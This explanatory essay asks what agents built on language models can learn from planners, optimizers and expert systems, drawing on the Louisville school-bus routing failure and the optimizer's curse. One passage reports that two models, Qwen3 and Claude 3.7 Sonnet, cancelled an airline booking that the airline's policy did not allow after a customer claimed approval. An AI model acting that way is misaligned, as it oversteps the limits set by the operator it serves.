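# Safety lessons from planners, optimizers and expert systems for agents built on language models

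## Planners, optimizers and expert systems, and how they are joined to language models

Automated planners, mathematical optimizers and expert systems are programs that work out what to do from an explicit description of a problem. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. An optimizer finds the quantities that minimize a cost or maximize a profit within stated limits. An expert system applies human-written if-then rules to the facts of a case. Businesses and governments have relied on these programs for decades to assign airline crews to flights, route deliveries and check orders for complex equipment.

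Unlike planners, optimizers and expert systems, a large language model is a neural network that has learned to produce text by training on a great deal of it, and nobody wrote the rules it follows. Developers now use these models to build agents, which are programs in which the model's output triggers real actions such as cancelling a booking or deleting a file. Engineers know a good deal about how the older systems fail and how to check them, but how much of that knowledge applies to agents is an open question. It matters in practice because some agents, called hybrid agents, now combine a language model with a planner, a solver or a set of rules.

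### Planning

*Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2025) traces planning, one of the oldest branches of artificial intelligence, to the 1960s and to Shakey, an early mobile robot. Classical planning, the basic form, assumes that the planner has full information and that actions have no random effects. A classical planning problem has six parts: a finite set of states, a starting state, a set of goal states, the actions available in each state, a function that gives the next state after each action, and a cost for each action.

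A small delivery problem shows how the parts work. It is close to one that Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) use as an illustration in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. A truck and a package are both in Paris, and the package has to get to London. There are three actions.

| Action | Preconditions (must be true before) | Effects (true after) |
|---|---|---|
| load the package in city X | package at X; truck at X | package in truck; package no longer at X |
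| drive from X to Y | truck at X; road from X to Y | truck at Y; truck no longer at X |
| unload the package in city X | package in truck; truck at X | package at X; package no longer in truck |

The starting state lists three facts: the truck is in Paris, the package is in Paris, and a road runs from Paris to London. The goal is one fact, that the package is in London. The plan is to load the package in Paris, drive to London and unload it there. Unloading in London requires the package to be in the truck and the truck to be in London. Loading meets the first condition, and driving meets the second. A plan that begins with driving fails because the package is still in Paris and the description includes no road back. A planner tries such branches, drops those that can't lead to the goal, and continues until it reaches a goal state.

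Researchers usually write these problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. The table above corresponds to the reusable domain model, which describes the available actions, when each is possible and what each changes. A separate problem file gives the objects, the starting state and the goal.

Real problems are much larger. Tests by Corrêa and colleagues include one kind of puzzle with up to 477 blocks to restack and plans of more than a thousand steps. Finding a plan is in general PSPACE-hard, so computer scientists believe no algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Checking that a plan is valid is easy by comparison. A short program steps through the actions, tests each precondition, applies each effect and checks that the final state meets the goal. Checking that no better plan exists is as hard as planning itself. A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid,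 and complete if it always finds a plan when one exists.

### Optimization

An optimizer works with quantities. The standard form, a linear program, is:

minimize c·x subject to Ax ≤ b

Here x is the list of quantities to choose and c is the list of unit costs, so the objective, c·x, is the total cost. Each row of the matrix A, with the matching entry of b, defines one constraint. A choice of x that satisfies every constraint is feasible. A solver is a general program for problems of this kind, and it returns a feasible x with the lowest total cost.

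Suppose a firm has to move 11 tonnes of goods. A truck carries 5 tonnes and costs 100; a van carries 2 tonnes and costs 45. With T trucks and V vans, the firm wants to minimize 100T + 45V subject to 5T + 2V ≥ 11, where T and V cannot be negative. (Multiplying the constraints by −1 puts them in the ≤ form.) The truck is cheaper per tonne, so the cheapest solution is 2.2 trucks and no vans, which costs 220.

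The linear program's answer of 2.2 trucks is unusable because trucks can't be divided. Rounding down to two trucks leaves a tonne behind, and rounding up to three costs 300. The best whole-number answer is one truck and three vans, which carry exactly 11 tonnes for 235, and rounding 2.2 can't produce it. Requiring whole numbers turns the linear program into an integer program, which is much harder to solve. Known algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, while integer programming is NP-hard. A common method is branch and bound. The solver first allows fractions, which shows that no answer can cost less than 220. It then splits the problem into cases, such as at most two trucks or at least three. The second case can't cost less than 300, so once the solver has found the answer at 235, it can discard that branch. Integer programs can also represent yes-or-no decisions, such as whether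 to open a depot, using variables that can only be 0 or 1.

### If-then rules

An expert system has a store of rules, a store of facts and an inference engine, the program that matches one against the other. An airline's cancellation policy makes a convenient example. Winikoff, in *LLM-Symbolic Systems*, describes one from τ²-bench, a test of language models in customer service. A customer may cancel within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline has cancelled the flight, or on a business-class ticket, or if insurance covers the reason. In every case no part of the trip may already have been used. Part of the policy, with an invented rule about illness to make the chain longer, looks like this as rules:

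1. IF the booking is less than 24 hours old, THEN there are grounds to cancel.
2. IF the reason is illness, THEN insurance covers the reason.
3. IF the customer has insurance AND insurance covers the reason, THEN there are grounds to cancel.
4. IF there are grounds to cancel AND no part of the trip has been used, THEN allow the cancellation.

An insured customer booked 30 hours ago, has fallen ill and has not yet flown. Rule 1 does not fire, but rule 2 does, and it adds to the store the new fact that insurance covers the reason. That fact allows rule 3 to fire, and then rule 4 fires. Without the insurance, the chain stops after rule 2. This process of working from facts to conclusions is called forward chaining. An engine can also chain backward, starting from the question and looking for rules that would answer it. In both cases, the sequence of firings also serves as an explanation of the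 result.

### Verification and validation

All of these programs take as given a specification, which is a formal statement of what the answer must achieve and avoid. Verification is checking that a system or an answer meets its specification. Validation is checking that the specification matches what people want, and that the model of the world behind it matches how the world behaves. Planning researchers call a program that checks plans a "validator", though by these definitions it does verification.

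Soundness is entirely a matter of verification. Suppose the package in Paris contains a vaccine that spoils without refrigeration. The domain model has no facts about temperature, so a sound planner returns the same three steps, a checker approves them, and a spoiled vaccine arrives in London. Both programs work correctly, but the domain model omits a fact that matters, and a faster or more rigorous planner would not fix that. Similarly, a rule engine can apply a cancellation policy correctly when the policy itself is bad.

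Proposals to bring mathematical proof to AI safety face this boundary too. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes systems with three parts: a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the chance of failure. The guarantee holds relative to the world model, so the model should cover every future effect that bears on safety. Checking that it does is part of validation, which becomes a larger share of the remaining work as AI makes proofs easier to produce. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of a British government research programme, that "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The trust base is whatever has to be correct for a guarantee to hold.

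### Three ways of joining them to a language model

In one arrangement, the language model writes the formal problem and a planner or solver then solves it. For example, a user describes a delivery in ordinary words, and the model translates the description into PDDL or into an objective and constraints. This is useful because writing an accurate formal description is often the bottleneck in using a planner, as Katz and colleagues note. *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025) surveys about 80 papers on the idea. Its weak point is formulation error, in which the formal problem runs but differs from the one the user meant. A sound solver does not prevent this error, because it solves whatever problem it receives. Large problems are also difficult. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026) finds that the promised verifiability and scalability do not always hold, and tests a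 remedy in which the model writes a compact program instead of the full PDDL.

Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Planning in the LLM Era*, favour having the language model write a solver for a whole family of problems. People can then verify the solver and run it with little or no help from the language model.

Alternatively, the language model proposes an answer and a conventional program checks it. Corrêa and colleagues gave language models 360 new planning tasks, written in PDDL by the researchers' own generators, with one attempt at each and no tools. A program called VAL checked every plan. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, and the best conventional planner in the comparison, with 30 minutes per task, solved 234. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, solved none. Because VAL rejects every invalid plan, it makes the combination a sound planner even though the language model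 alone is not. The combination is still not complete, and a failed check leaves the user with no plan. The check also depends on the formal problem being correct. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) gives up that assurance for convenience. A language model translates a plan from ordinary language into a formal model, and a model checker, which explores every state of such a model, tests the result, so a mistranslated plan could pass.

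The remaining arrangement lets the language model choose actions as it goes, but only within formal limits. A program sits between the model and its tools and blocks calls that break a rule, though it doesn't ensure that the permitted calls are good choices. In Winikoff's airline example, a customer asked to cancel a booking that was more than 24 but less than 48 hours old, and claimed to have approval. Alibaba's Qwen3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet both compared the dates, ignored the times and cancelled it. Building Rule 1 above into the cancellation tool would have stopped both. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) apply the pattern to a therapy assistant, with a guard that enforces explicit moral rules.

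### Have AI researchers neglected these methods?

Several groups say these fields are neglected, and most of those groups come from the fields themselves. Their criticism has two parts, one about planning and one about agent safety.

Katz and colleagues (2025) object to an "abundance of recent works" that repeat errors the planning field had already made and corrected. Some researchers present planners with no soundness guarantee and no independent check. Others use a language model to grade the plans, or take test puzzles from websites that also publish the solutions, which a model may have memorized. In one dataset, an automatic translation turned the action "get-pop", fetching a soda, into "get population of an object". These faults are real and the examples are specific, but this is a position paper and does not count how many papers have them.

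There is also evidence of change since then. Corrêa and colleagues say that they followed the Katz guidelines, and their design supports this. They used new tasks, an independent checker, and winners of the planning field's own competition as the baseline. Their one departure was to add a test that replaces meaningful names with random strings, which Katz and colleagues warn may be unreliable for language models. In that test, the number of tasks Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fell only from 245 to 231.

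*LLM Agentic System Safety Requires Hybrid Alignment*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that research concentrates on training the neural network and pays too little attention to memory, tools and the other symbolic parts. Its example is a rule against helping to produce weapons. A language model can recognize a dangerous combination of facts but has no access to what a user has gathered across many sessions, while the memory system stores the full record but cannot judge it. The agent can therefore fail even when each part works correctly. In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) argue that training cannot make actions safe, because the harm depends on what authority the user granted, which is not in the text the model receives. Bloomfield and Rushby, who work on the assurance of critical systems, complain that attention has moved from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI"; they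 think the opposite shift is needed.

Those are arguments. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, supply a count. They reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of tool-using agents:

- 49 state no safety requirement at all.
- 19 give only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word.
- 7 state rules precise enough to check.
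- 5 were too unclear to classify.

They then examined the written policies for three agents, an airline assistant, a car voice assistant and a medical records assistant, to see which rules ordinary program code could enforce. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules (74%), and all but five of those 93 needed only simple checks. The other 33 rules mostly concerned matters such as tone, invented facts and common sense.

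This is the best evidence for neglect, but its scope is limited. Benchmarks show what researchers measure, which may not be what companies deploy. The search also left out papers on robots and self-driving vehicles, where one would expect more formal checking. One of the three policies came largely from a language model, since the medical benchmark had no safety policy of its own. Hong and colleagues themselves cite around ten recent systems that place formal limits on agents.

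*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" among its priorities. Byron Cook founded an automated reasoning group at Amazon's cloud business more than a decade ago. According to Software Engineering Daily's *Formal Methods as Agent Guardrails*, the group's work underlies products that include guardrails for AI. Ammann's programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run since 2024 and moved £18 million from machine learning into tools for formal modelling and proof. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that commercial models were improving so fast that training models separately for the task had lost much of its value. The programme began by seeking agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified gatekeeper, but Ammann now thinks timely international agreement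 is less likely.

Researchers still work on these methods, but the effort is small. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, part of an annual survey of technical safety research, estimates that between 10 and 100 people work full time in that area. This may partly reflect the difficulty of the work rather than neglect. *Trustworthy AI Agents Require the Integration of Large Language Models* (2025), which argues for combining language models with formal methods, concedes that formal methods are hard to learn, scale poorly and adapt badly to everyday applications. Those are fair reasons not to prove theorems about a general-purpose assistant, but they don't justify leaving a simple check out of an airline agent's booking tool. A single comparison there would prevent the agent from cancelling a flight the customer has already taken.

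## Objectives and constraints that leave something out

An optimizer, like a check in a booking tool, enforces only the rules that somebody wrote down. But a missing rule usually does more damage in an optimizer, because the best-scoring plan tends to sacrifice whatever the rules don't protect. Some of the best-documented cases involve school buses. Louisville, Boston and San Francisco all used optimization to redesign bus routes or school hours. Louisville's plan failed on its first day, Boston adopted new routes but not new hours, and San Francisco changed the schedule of every school in the district.

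### Why the best plan uses up every tolerance

In a linear program, cost changes at a constant rate in any given direction. Unless all plans cost the same, a plan that meets every constraint with room to spare can be changed in some direction that lowers the cost, and the cost keeps falling until a constraint blocks the way. The plan can then move along that constraint in any direction that still lowers the cost, until another constraint blocks it. This process ends at a corner of the feasible region, a point where at least as many constraints hold exactly as there are quantities to choose. If a linear program has a best solution and its feasible region has corners, at least one corner is a best solution.

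In the previous section, the problem of the firm with 11 tonnes to move has two corners, one with 2.2 trucks and no vans for 220 and the other with 5.5 vans and no trucks for 247.50. The cheaper plan has capacity for exactly 11 tonnes, with none to spare, because spare capacity costs money and the objective assigns it no value.

The same thing happens to any allowance that saves money and has no price. Suppose a school district needs 650 buses if every bus arrives just before the bell, and each minute of earlier arrival saves two buses, because buses can then fit in more runs. The district allows up to 40 minutes. With e for the minutes of early arrival, the problem is:

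minimize 650 − 2e subject to 0 ≤ e ≤ 40

The answer is e = 40, exactly at the limit, with 570 buses. The objective does not count children waiting outside a locked school, so only the limit protects them.

Adding a constant penalty for each minute of waiting only moves the answer from one extreme to the other. If the district counts each minute as equal to w extra buses, the objective becomes 650 − 2e + we. At w = 1.9 the best answer is still 40 minutes, and at w = 2.1 it jumps to zero. To get an answer in between, the penalty per minute has to rise with the wait. Adding e²/20 instead of we, for example, gives 20 minutes and 610 buses.

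Often what people mean is that long waits are acceptable now and then. That is a statement about how many runs have long waits, and a limit on each run can't express it. If eᵢ is the early arrival on run i, then "eᵢ ≤ 40 for every run" permits 40 minutes on all of them. Limiting waits of more than 15 minutes to one run in twenty takes extra variables, each yᵢ being 0 or 1, for N runs:

eᵢ ≤ 15 + 25yᵢ for every run i

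y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N ≤ 0.05N

A colleague who hears "up to 40 minutes if you have to" understands that less time is better, but a solver that receives only the limit of 40 treats any time up to 40 minutes as equally acceptable.

The corner result does not hold exactly for real bus routing, which requires whole numbers and often uses programs that find good answers rather than the best one. The answers still tend toward the limits. This is a separate problem from errors in the numbers, since it arises even when every number is right.

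### Louisville, 9 August 2023

Jefferson County Public Schools, which serves Louisville, Kentucky, had about 93,000 students and a worsening shortage of bus drivers. In 2021 it hired a routing firm, AlphaRoute, to find school start times and bus routes that would need fewer drivers. The new routes began on the first day of school, 9 August 2023, and most buses ran late. The fullest account is *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, an audit the district commissioned from the consulting firm Prismatic Services. The auditors conducted 101 interviews and visited 32 schools.

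Two other changes began the same morning. Families in West Louisville gained the right to choose a school close to home, while older students kept their places under the old boundaries, so buses had to serve both the old and new boundaries. Staff had estimated that this change alone would take 100 to 125 more routes. The district also went from two main start times to three (7:40, 8:40 and 9:40) so that one bus could make three runs in a morning. The district had ended the previous year with 731 routes, and AlphaRoute's plan used 567 buses.

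AlphaRoute had asked the district to fill in a spreadsheet of aims and limits. The district wanted efficiency for the sake of its students, and named later starts for teenagers, less crowded buses and shorter rides. AlphaRoute's note beside this began "reduce bus count" and went on to which schools should move. Crowding and ride length survived only as limits. Several other limits became looser on the way from the district's answers to AlphaRoute's figures:

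| Setting | District's answer | AlphaRoute's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per stop | "60?" | 30 |
| Extra seconds per student getting on or off | "10?" | 5 |
| Minutes between a bus's arrival and the opening bell | "15-20?" | 5 |
| Minutes at a school before the next run | "probably 5-10" | 5 |
| Longest ride, in minutes | 60, formerly the target | 70, or 90 for magnet schools |

(Magnet schools offer special programmes and draw students from across the district.)

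The question marks are the district's. The auditors take them as a sign that the person answering did not know what figures the buses were then running on. Each change made a plan with few buses easier to find but harder for a driver to complete. On an invented run with 15 stops and 50 students, stopping and boarding take 15 × 60 + 50 × 10 = 1,400 seconds, or about 23 minutes, at the district's figures and half that at AlphaRoute's. If the district's guesses were right, a driver with three such runs is 35 minutes behind by the end of the morning, even without traffic. Five minutes before the bell is also too little time for a student who depends on the school breakfast to collect and eat it.

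The early drop-off followed the pattern of the small example above. Buses in the previous year's plan could arrive up to 55 minutes before the bell, so a limit of 40 was an improvement. Some staff told the auditors they had made clear that 40 minutes was for exceptions. But the spreadsheet entry for one scenario is just "40 minutes", AlphaRoute treated 40 as generally acceptable in its progress reports, and the final schedule used it widely. The same allowance let a bus arrive 40 minutes after dismissal in the afternoon, so teachers had to supervise the waiting students. None of the seven other districts the auditors surveyed allowed more than 15 minutes.

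Something similar happened when the district agreed to "un-mirror" routes, giving students different buses in the morning and afternoon, where this would reduce the number of buses. The district had not historically run its buses that way, but the auditors estimated that 80 to 90% of the new routes were un-mirrored.

The plan's ridership figure, by contrast, was too high. AlphaRoute received a list of every student eligible for a bus, about 63,000, and no estimate of how many would ride. The state's count for the previous year was about 50,000 a day, and drivers counted 51,109 in December 2023. One district leader said they relied on "gut feeling" about ridership. Anne Arundel County in Maryland, with slightly more eligible students and a larger area, counted its riders, deliberately assigned some buses more students than they had seats, and ran 519 buses on three start times. Louisville's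 plan therefore had spare seats, at least on paper, but allowed too little time.

The bus plan mostly left out two schools, Byck Elementary and W.E.B. DuBois. It had no stops for about 1,500 students who had kept their old schools, or for special education students at five schools. It also left out daycare centres, and one principal reported that a bus had left 40 children half a mile from their daycare. Some stops required children to cross a multilane road with no crosswalk.

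The staff most likely to notice these problems saw the routes last. The district had refused the transportation director's request to join the planning. In January 2023 AlphaRoute sent an update describing a solution with about 570 buses, "longer walking distances" and "longer time on bus for students". The update included proposed start times and charts of how many buses would be on the road, but not how many students would walk further or ride longer, or by how much. The district had expected routes in March but received the final version around 17 July. An AlphaRoute representative later told the auditors that these routes were meant to be only "about 80% complete". The route coordinators then worked 35 days in a row fixing them. When one school pointed out that some of its buses would arrive more than an hour after dismissal, the central office essentially replied "let's see what happens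 on the first day of school."

### How delays add up over several runs

Louisville's drivers were used to making two runs each morning and afternoon. Under the new schedule, 382 of 554 buses made three or more runs in the morning, and 324 of 564 made four or five in the afternoon.

Suppose each run is on time with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that all of a bus's runs are on time is 0.8 multiplied by itself once for each run:

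| Runs | Chance that all are on time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.33 |

A planner who looks at one run at a time sees that each is on time four times in five, but a driver with five runs completes all of them on time about one day in three.

A bus that finishes one run late starts the next one late, so real delays are not independent. If the schedule has no slack, one late run makes every later run late, and the table then also gives the chance that the last run is on time. Slack between runs lets a bus recover. An optimizer whose only objective is to use fewer buses will tend to remove this slack, because it can fit extra runs into the idle minutes.

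The satellite tracking data from 9 August are consistent with this. At schools that started at 7:40, 55% of recorded arrivals were on time, compared with 26% at 8:40 and 17% at 9:40. If each run had a 0.55 chance of staying on schedule and there was no slack to recover from delays, the shares would be 55%, 30% and 17%. Not every bus served all three start times, so the model shouldn't fit this closely, but chained delays would produce this kind of decline. The pattern was still there in December, when 56% of principals surveyed at the earliest schools said their last morning bus arrived by the bell, compared with 3% at the middle group and none at the latest. The auditors' visits to a dozen schools in January, a much smaller sample, found late buses at all three start times.

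Across the whole first morning, 68% of tracked arrivals came after the bell. In the afternoon, 57% came after dismissal, and 16% came more than 45 minutes after it. These figures have some error. The system recorded no arrival in 225 morning cases, and it may have counted some buses as late because transfer depots were close to schools.

Mileage is perhaps the clearest example of a quantity left out of the objective. The district's buses drove 999,211 miles in December 2023, 45% more than the 687,411 they drove in December 2022, even though there were far fewer buses and both months had 16 school days. AlphaRoute had expected un-mirrored routes to reduce annual mileage, but its written aim was to reduce the number of buses. The auditors think the most likely causes of the increase are the un-mirrored routes and a sharp drop in the use of depots, where students change buses.

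### The 5,000 added stops

AlphaRoute blamed changes made after it delivered its solution. In a press release, it said its staff had found 5,000 more stops in the system than in that solution. It said that on some routes, nobody had updated the travel times to allow for the extra stops or adjusted the same bus's later trips.

The number is right. Stops rose from 33,363 to 38,389, an increase of 15% (the audit prints 13%). But Prismatic Services replied that at least some of the new stops repaired faults in the original plan, and estimated how many each fault required:

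- 3,000 for students who had kept their old schools and had no stops
- 1,250 for students who had a stop only in the morning or only in the afternoon
- 298 for daycare centres and similar places
- 200 for the two missing schools
- 200 to put stops on the correct side of the road
- 70 to relieve overloaded buses

These figures add up to 5,018, almost exactly the number of stops added, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems. The largest figure is right only if each of the 1,500 students needed their own stop in the morning and another in the afternoon, and some could surely have shared. Neither AlphaRoute nor the district could say why each stop had been added.

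AlphaRoute's explanation of the delays is plausible, since extra stops with no extra time do make buses late, and the schedule had too little slack to absorb them. But it doesn't account for the many buses that were already due to arrive late when the district's staff first examined the routes in mid-July. On balance, the auditors' argument is more convincing, though they can't say how much of the lateness came from the plan and how much from the repairs.

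Optimization was only part of the failure. *Findings Regarding JCPS Transportation Efficiency and Effectiveness* (Prieto, 2024), which presented the audit firm's conclusions to Kentucky legislators, lists weak project management, no early warning system and no time in the schedule for testing among the problems. The district had considered changing a small number of schools in 2022, but it dropped that idea and changed everything together a year later. Even with a better model, the district would have had no time to test it. A trial at a few schools would probably have exposed the 30-second stops within a day or two.

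### Boston and San Francisco

Boston had been more cautious. It kept more buses than its optimizer needed and left extra time between runs, while Louisville did neither. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes a routing method that generates several sets of routes for each school and then picks the combination that works best for the whole city. The method needed 530 buses to serve Boston's schools, compared with 650 for routes drawn by hand. The city removed only 50 buses in the first year, about 8% of the fleet, which left about 70 more than the method needed and still saved nearly $5 million. The average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. The researchers also had buses arrive 10 or 15 minutes before school, although unloading might take only three, so that a delay was less likely to carry over to the next run.

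The same team then worked on Boston's start times, which had hardly changed since 1990. In a survey, parents and staff agreed on little, even within a single school, and each extra point of overall satisfaction could require dozens more buses. The district instead settled on four aims based on broader values: fewer high schools starting before 8:00, fewer elementary schools ending after 4:00, priority for schools with many special education students, and savings to spend in classrooms. The optimizer used a weighted average of such aims, and the researchers explored tens of thousands of trade-offs. In December 2017 the school committee unanimously approved a policy based on these aims. The proposed schedule cut the share of high school students starting before 8:00 from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%.

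Some families protested, and the district put the plan on hold. Bertsimas and colleagues link the delay to how much the plan would have changed. None of the four aims measures how large the change is for a family or whether a young child starts very early. If high schools leave the early slots and buses still need a first run, giving those slots to younger children is the option that best serves the aims. The researchers call the families' concerns legitimate and correctly say that the model can include them as further objectives, but the families had already seen a schedule that did not account for them.

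San Francisco changed the hours of all 133 of its schools in 2021 and saves more than $5 million a year on transport, according to *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, the paper on the project. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) explains how the district chose. Its leaders received tools for exploring thousands of schedules that were all close to the cheapest, rather than a single recommendation. For each one, they could see the transport cost, the community's preferences and the disruption to existing routines. In a survey the year after the changes, a majority approved of them.

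The cheapest schedule is an extreme point, but a great many others may cost only slightly more. If a district sets a cost limit, such as 2% above the minimum, it can choose among the schedules within that limit for reasons that nobody wrote into the objective. For example, it can prefer a schedule that doesn't disrupt an after-school job or a grandparent's shift, and it doesn't have to put a price on either.

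In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) say that Boston's attempt failed because the people affected felt excluded, and that San Francisco's succeeded because the people affected could explore the options themselves. This reading is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. It covers only two cities and comes partly from Martin and Delarue, who worked on both projects. INFORMS describes district leaders using the tools, while Drossman and colleagues also mention parents and principals, a difference that matters if inclusion explains the result. San Francisco also had an outside reason to change that Boston lacked, because "the law was on the books", as the Darden School of Business puts it. Boston's leaders did see trade-offs, including a curve of satisfaction against cost. San Francisco seems to have added a measure of disruption and the chance to try out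 alternatives before anyone had committed to a schedule.

### Finding out what people want

Lian, who worked on the San Francisco project, describes a chicken-and-egg problem in an abstract for *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*. Policymakers know the aims and limits but need researchers to solve the problem, and the researchers don't know enough about the policy. Asking policymakers to write everything down first, which is roughly what Louisville's spreadsheet did, works badly because people find it hard to list what they care about without a concrete plan to look at. A head teacher, for example, may not think to mention breakfast until they see a schedule that makes it impossible.

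*Optimization Meets Participation*, a project on drawing school zones in San Francisco, also criticizes asking for preferences before anyone has seen a feasible map. People's ideal constraints often can't all be satisfied at once, so somebody has to decide which to relax. The project's solution is an iterative process in which people look at maps, change the constraints and look again.

A solved model can also help people find limits worth questioning. The constraints that hold exactly are the ones that shaped the answer. For a linear program, most solvers report a shadow price for each, which is how much the objective would improve if that limit were one unit looser. In the invented district above, the 40-minute limit has a shadow price of two buses per minute, which is a good reason to ask whether the district really meant 40 minutes. Integer programs have no exact equivalent, but an analyst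 can change a limit slightly, solve again and compare. Louisville's route coordinators would have learned more from a list of the limits the plan had reached, with the number of students affected by each, than they did from the bus charts, and they could have had that list in January.

Language models may make this back-and-forth easier. Drossman and colleagues tested this on a reduced version of the San Francisco problem, with ten schools and three possible start times, which gives 59,049 schedules. One language model, equipped with a solver, played the analyst, and another played a parent, principal or administrator. The second model had a hidden rule for scoring schedules but talked as such a person might. A principal, for example, was more likely to say that families dread an earlier start than to assign a weight to stability. Across nearly 3,500 conversations with different designs and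 personalities, a full discussion reached the best schedule under the hidden rule 65% of the time. A single exchange did so 17% of the time, even when the simulated person tried to say everything relevant at once.

The gap is large, and it is evidence against designing agents to take one instruction and go straight to a solver. It also matters for testing such agents, because most benchmarks supply a complete description of the problem and so skip the step that went wrong in Louisville. The 65% is less reassuring, since the problem was tiny and the analyst still missed the best schedule about one time in three. Each simulated person also had fixed preferences and talked to the analyst alone. In Boston, parents at the same school wanted different start times, and asking each of them better questions would have made that disagreement clearer but not resolved it.

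## How optimization magnifies errors in its data

Even when a model includes every aim and limit that matters, most of its numbers are estimates. A bus schedule, for example, depends on travel times, boarding times and the number of riders, and nobody knows these exactly. An optimizer treats the estimates as exact. It therefore tends to choose options whose estimates are too favourable, so the result falls short of what the model predicted even when the estimates are right on average. It also leaves no room for error in the constraints that limit the plan, so a small mistake in the data can make the plan unusable.

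### The optimizer's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler, decision analysts at Duke University, named the first of these effects in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Their simplest example, reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), has three options that are all worth exactly 0. An analyst estimates the value of each, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average. But the analyst picks the option with the highest estimate, which is below zero only when all three estimates are, a chance of one in eight. On average, the chosen option's estimate is 0.85, although its true value is 0.

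The 0.85 comes from the distribution of the highest estimate. If F(v) is the chance that one estimate is no higher than v, the chance that all three are no higher than v is F(v)³, and the average of that distribution is 3/(2√π), or about 0.85. With more options to choose from, the overestimate grows:

| Options compared | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
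| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | about 2 |

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes the figure for 30 from Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. The same arithmetic applies to a program that generates many answers and keeps the one an imperfect checker scores highest.

The effect doesn't depend on the options being equal or the errors being normal. Let V be an option's estimated value and μ its true value. Call the option the analyst chooses c, and the one that is truly best b. Then V_c ≥ V_b, because the analyst chose c, and μ_c ≤ μ_b, because b is the best. Subtracting gives:

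V_c − μ_c ≥ V_b − μ_b

The errors in the estimates don't affect which option is truly best, so the right-hand side averages zero. The disappointment, on the left-hand side, therefore averages zero or more. It averages exactly zero only if the analyst is certain to pick b.

Disappointment is smaller when the options are far apart, because errors are then less likely to change the choice. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average. The 2006 paper gave the average disappointment as 0.22. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this, attributing it to an error in their simulation, and showed that disappointment falls much more slowly with distance than they had reported. The 0.85 figure was correct. Ben-Haim's notes still show the old figures for separated options.

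Errors that would normally cancel out can add up when each one influences a choice. Suppose a firm buys 100 parts and gets a cost estimate for each from ten suppliers. Every supplier's true cost is $1,000 per part, and each estimate has a standard deviation of $50. If the firm picked suppliers at random, its estimate of the $100,000 total would typically be off by about $500. If it picks the lowest estimate for every part, it underestimates each part's cost by an average of 1.54 × $50, or $77, and expects to pay $92,300 in total. In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) recalls studying this version of the problem, with many separate choices, at about the same time as Smith and Winkler. He points out that the decisions need not be bad. In this example, no other choice of suppliers would have been cheaper, but the firm's budget is $7,700 too low.

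Errors that all the plans share are less harmful here. If a firm has the wrong fuel price and every plan uses the same amount of fuel, the mistake shifts every estimate equally and can't affect which plan is chosen. An optimizer may compare billions of plans, but most of them have many parts in common, so the overestimate is smaller than one would expect from the number of plans.

### Correcting for selection

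Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with what the analyst knew beforehand. Suppose the true values of such options vary around an average m with standard deviation τ, and the estimate has an error with standard deviation σ. If both are normally distributed, the expected true value of an option with estimate V is:

m + w(V − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

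The noisier the estimate, the smaller w is and the closer the result moves to the average. Suppose a firm's past route redesigns saved $100,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $20,000. A quick study with an error of $20,000 predicts that plan A will save $150,000. Here w is 0.5, and the corrected estimate is $125,000. A more careful study with an error of $10,000 predicts that plan B will save $140,000. Here w is 0.8, and the corrected estimate is $132,000. The correction lowers both estimates and puts plan B ahead. When some estimates are noisier than others, the curse can therefore lead to a worse choice as well as a false expectation.

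The correction works because each corrected estimate is the average true value of options with the same original estimate. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves that choosing the highest of these averages adds no bias. But the proof holds only if the analyst's prior beliefs match the real spread of true values. If the true values of three options and the errors in their estimates both have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 1.20 and the true value of that option averages 0.60. The correct w of 0.5 therefore removes the whole overestimate. An analyst who thinks the true values have a standard deviation of 2 uses a w of 0.8 and expects 0.96 on average, which is 0.36 too high.

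*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) applies the idea to large sets of experiments and lets the amount of correction differ between experiments, so the result depends less on a single prior. An alternative that needs no prior is to make two independent estimates of each option, choose by one and forecast with the other. The second estimate stays unbiased because it had no influence on the choice. This is why machine learning researchers keep test data separate from the data they use to select a model. The drawback is that the choice uses only part of the evidence.

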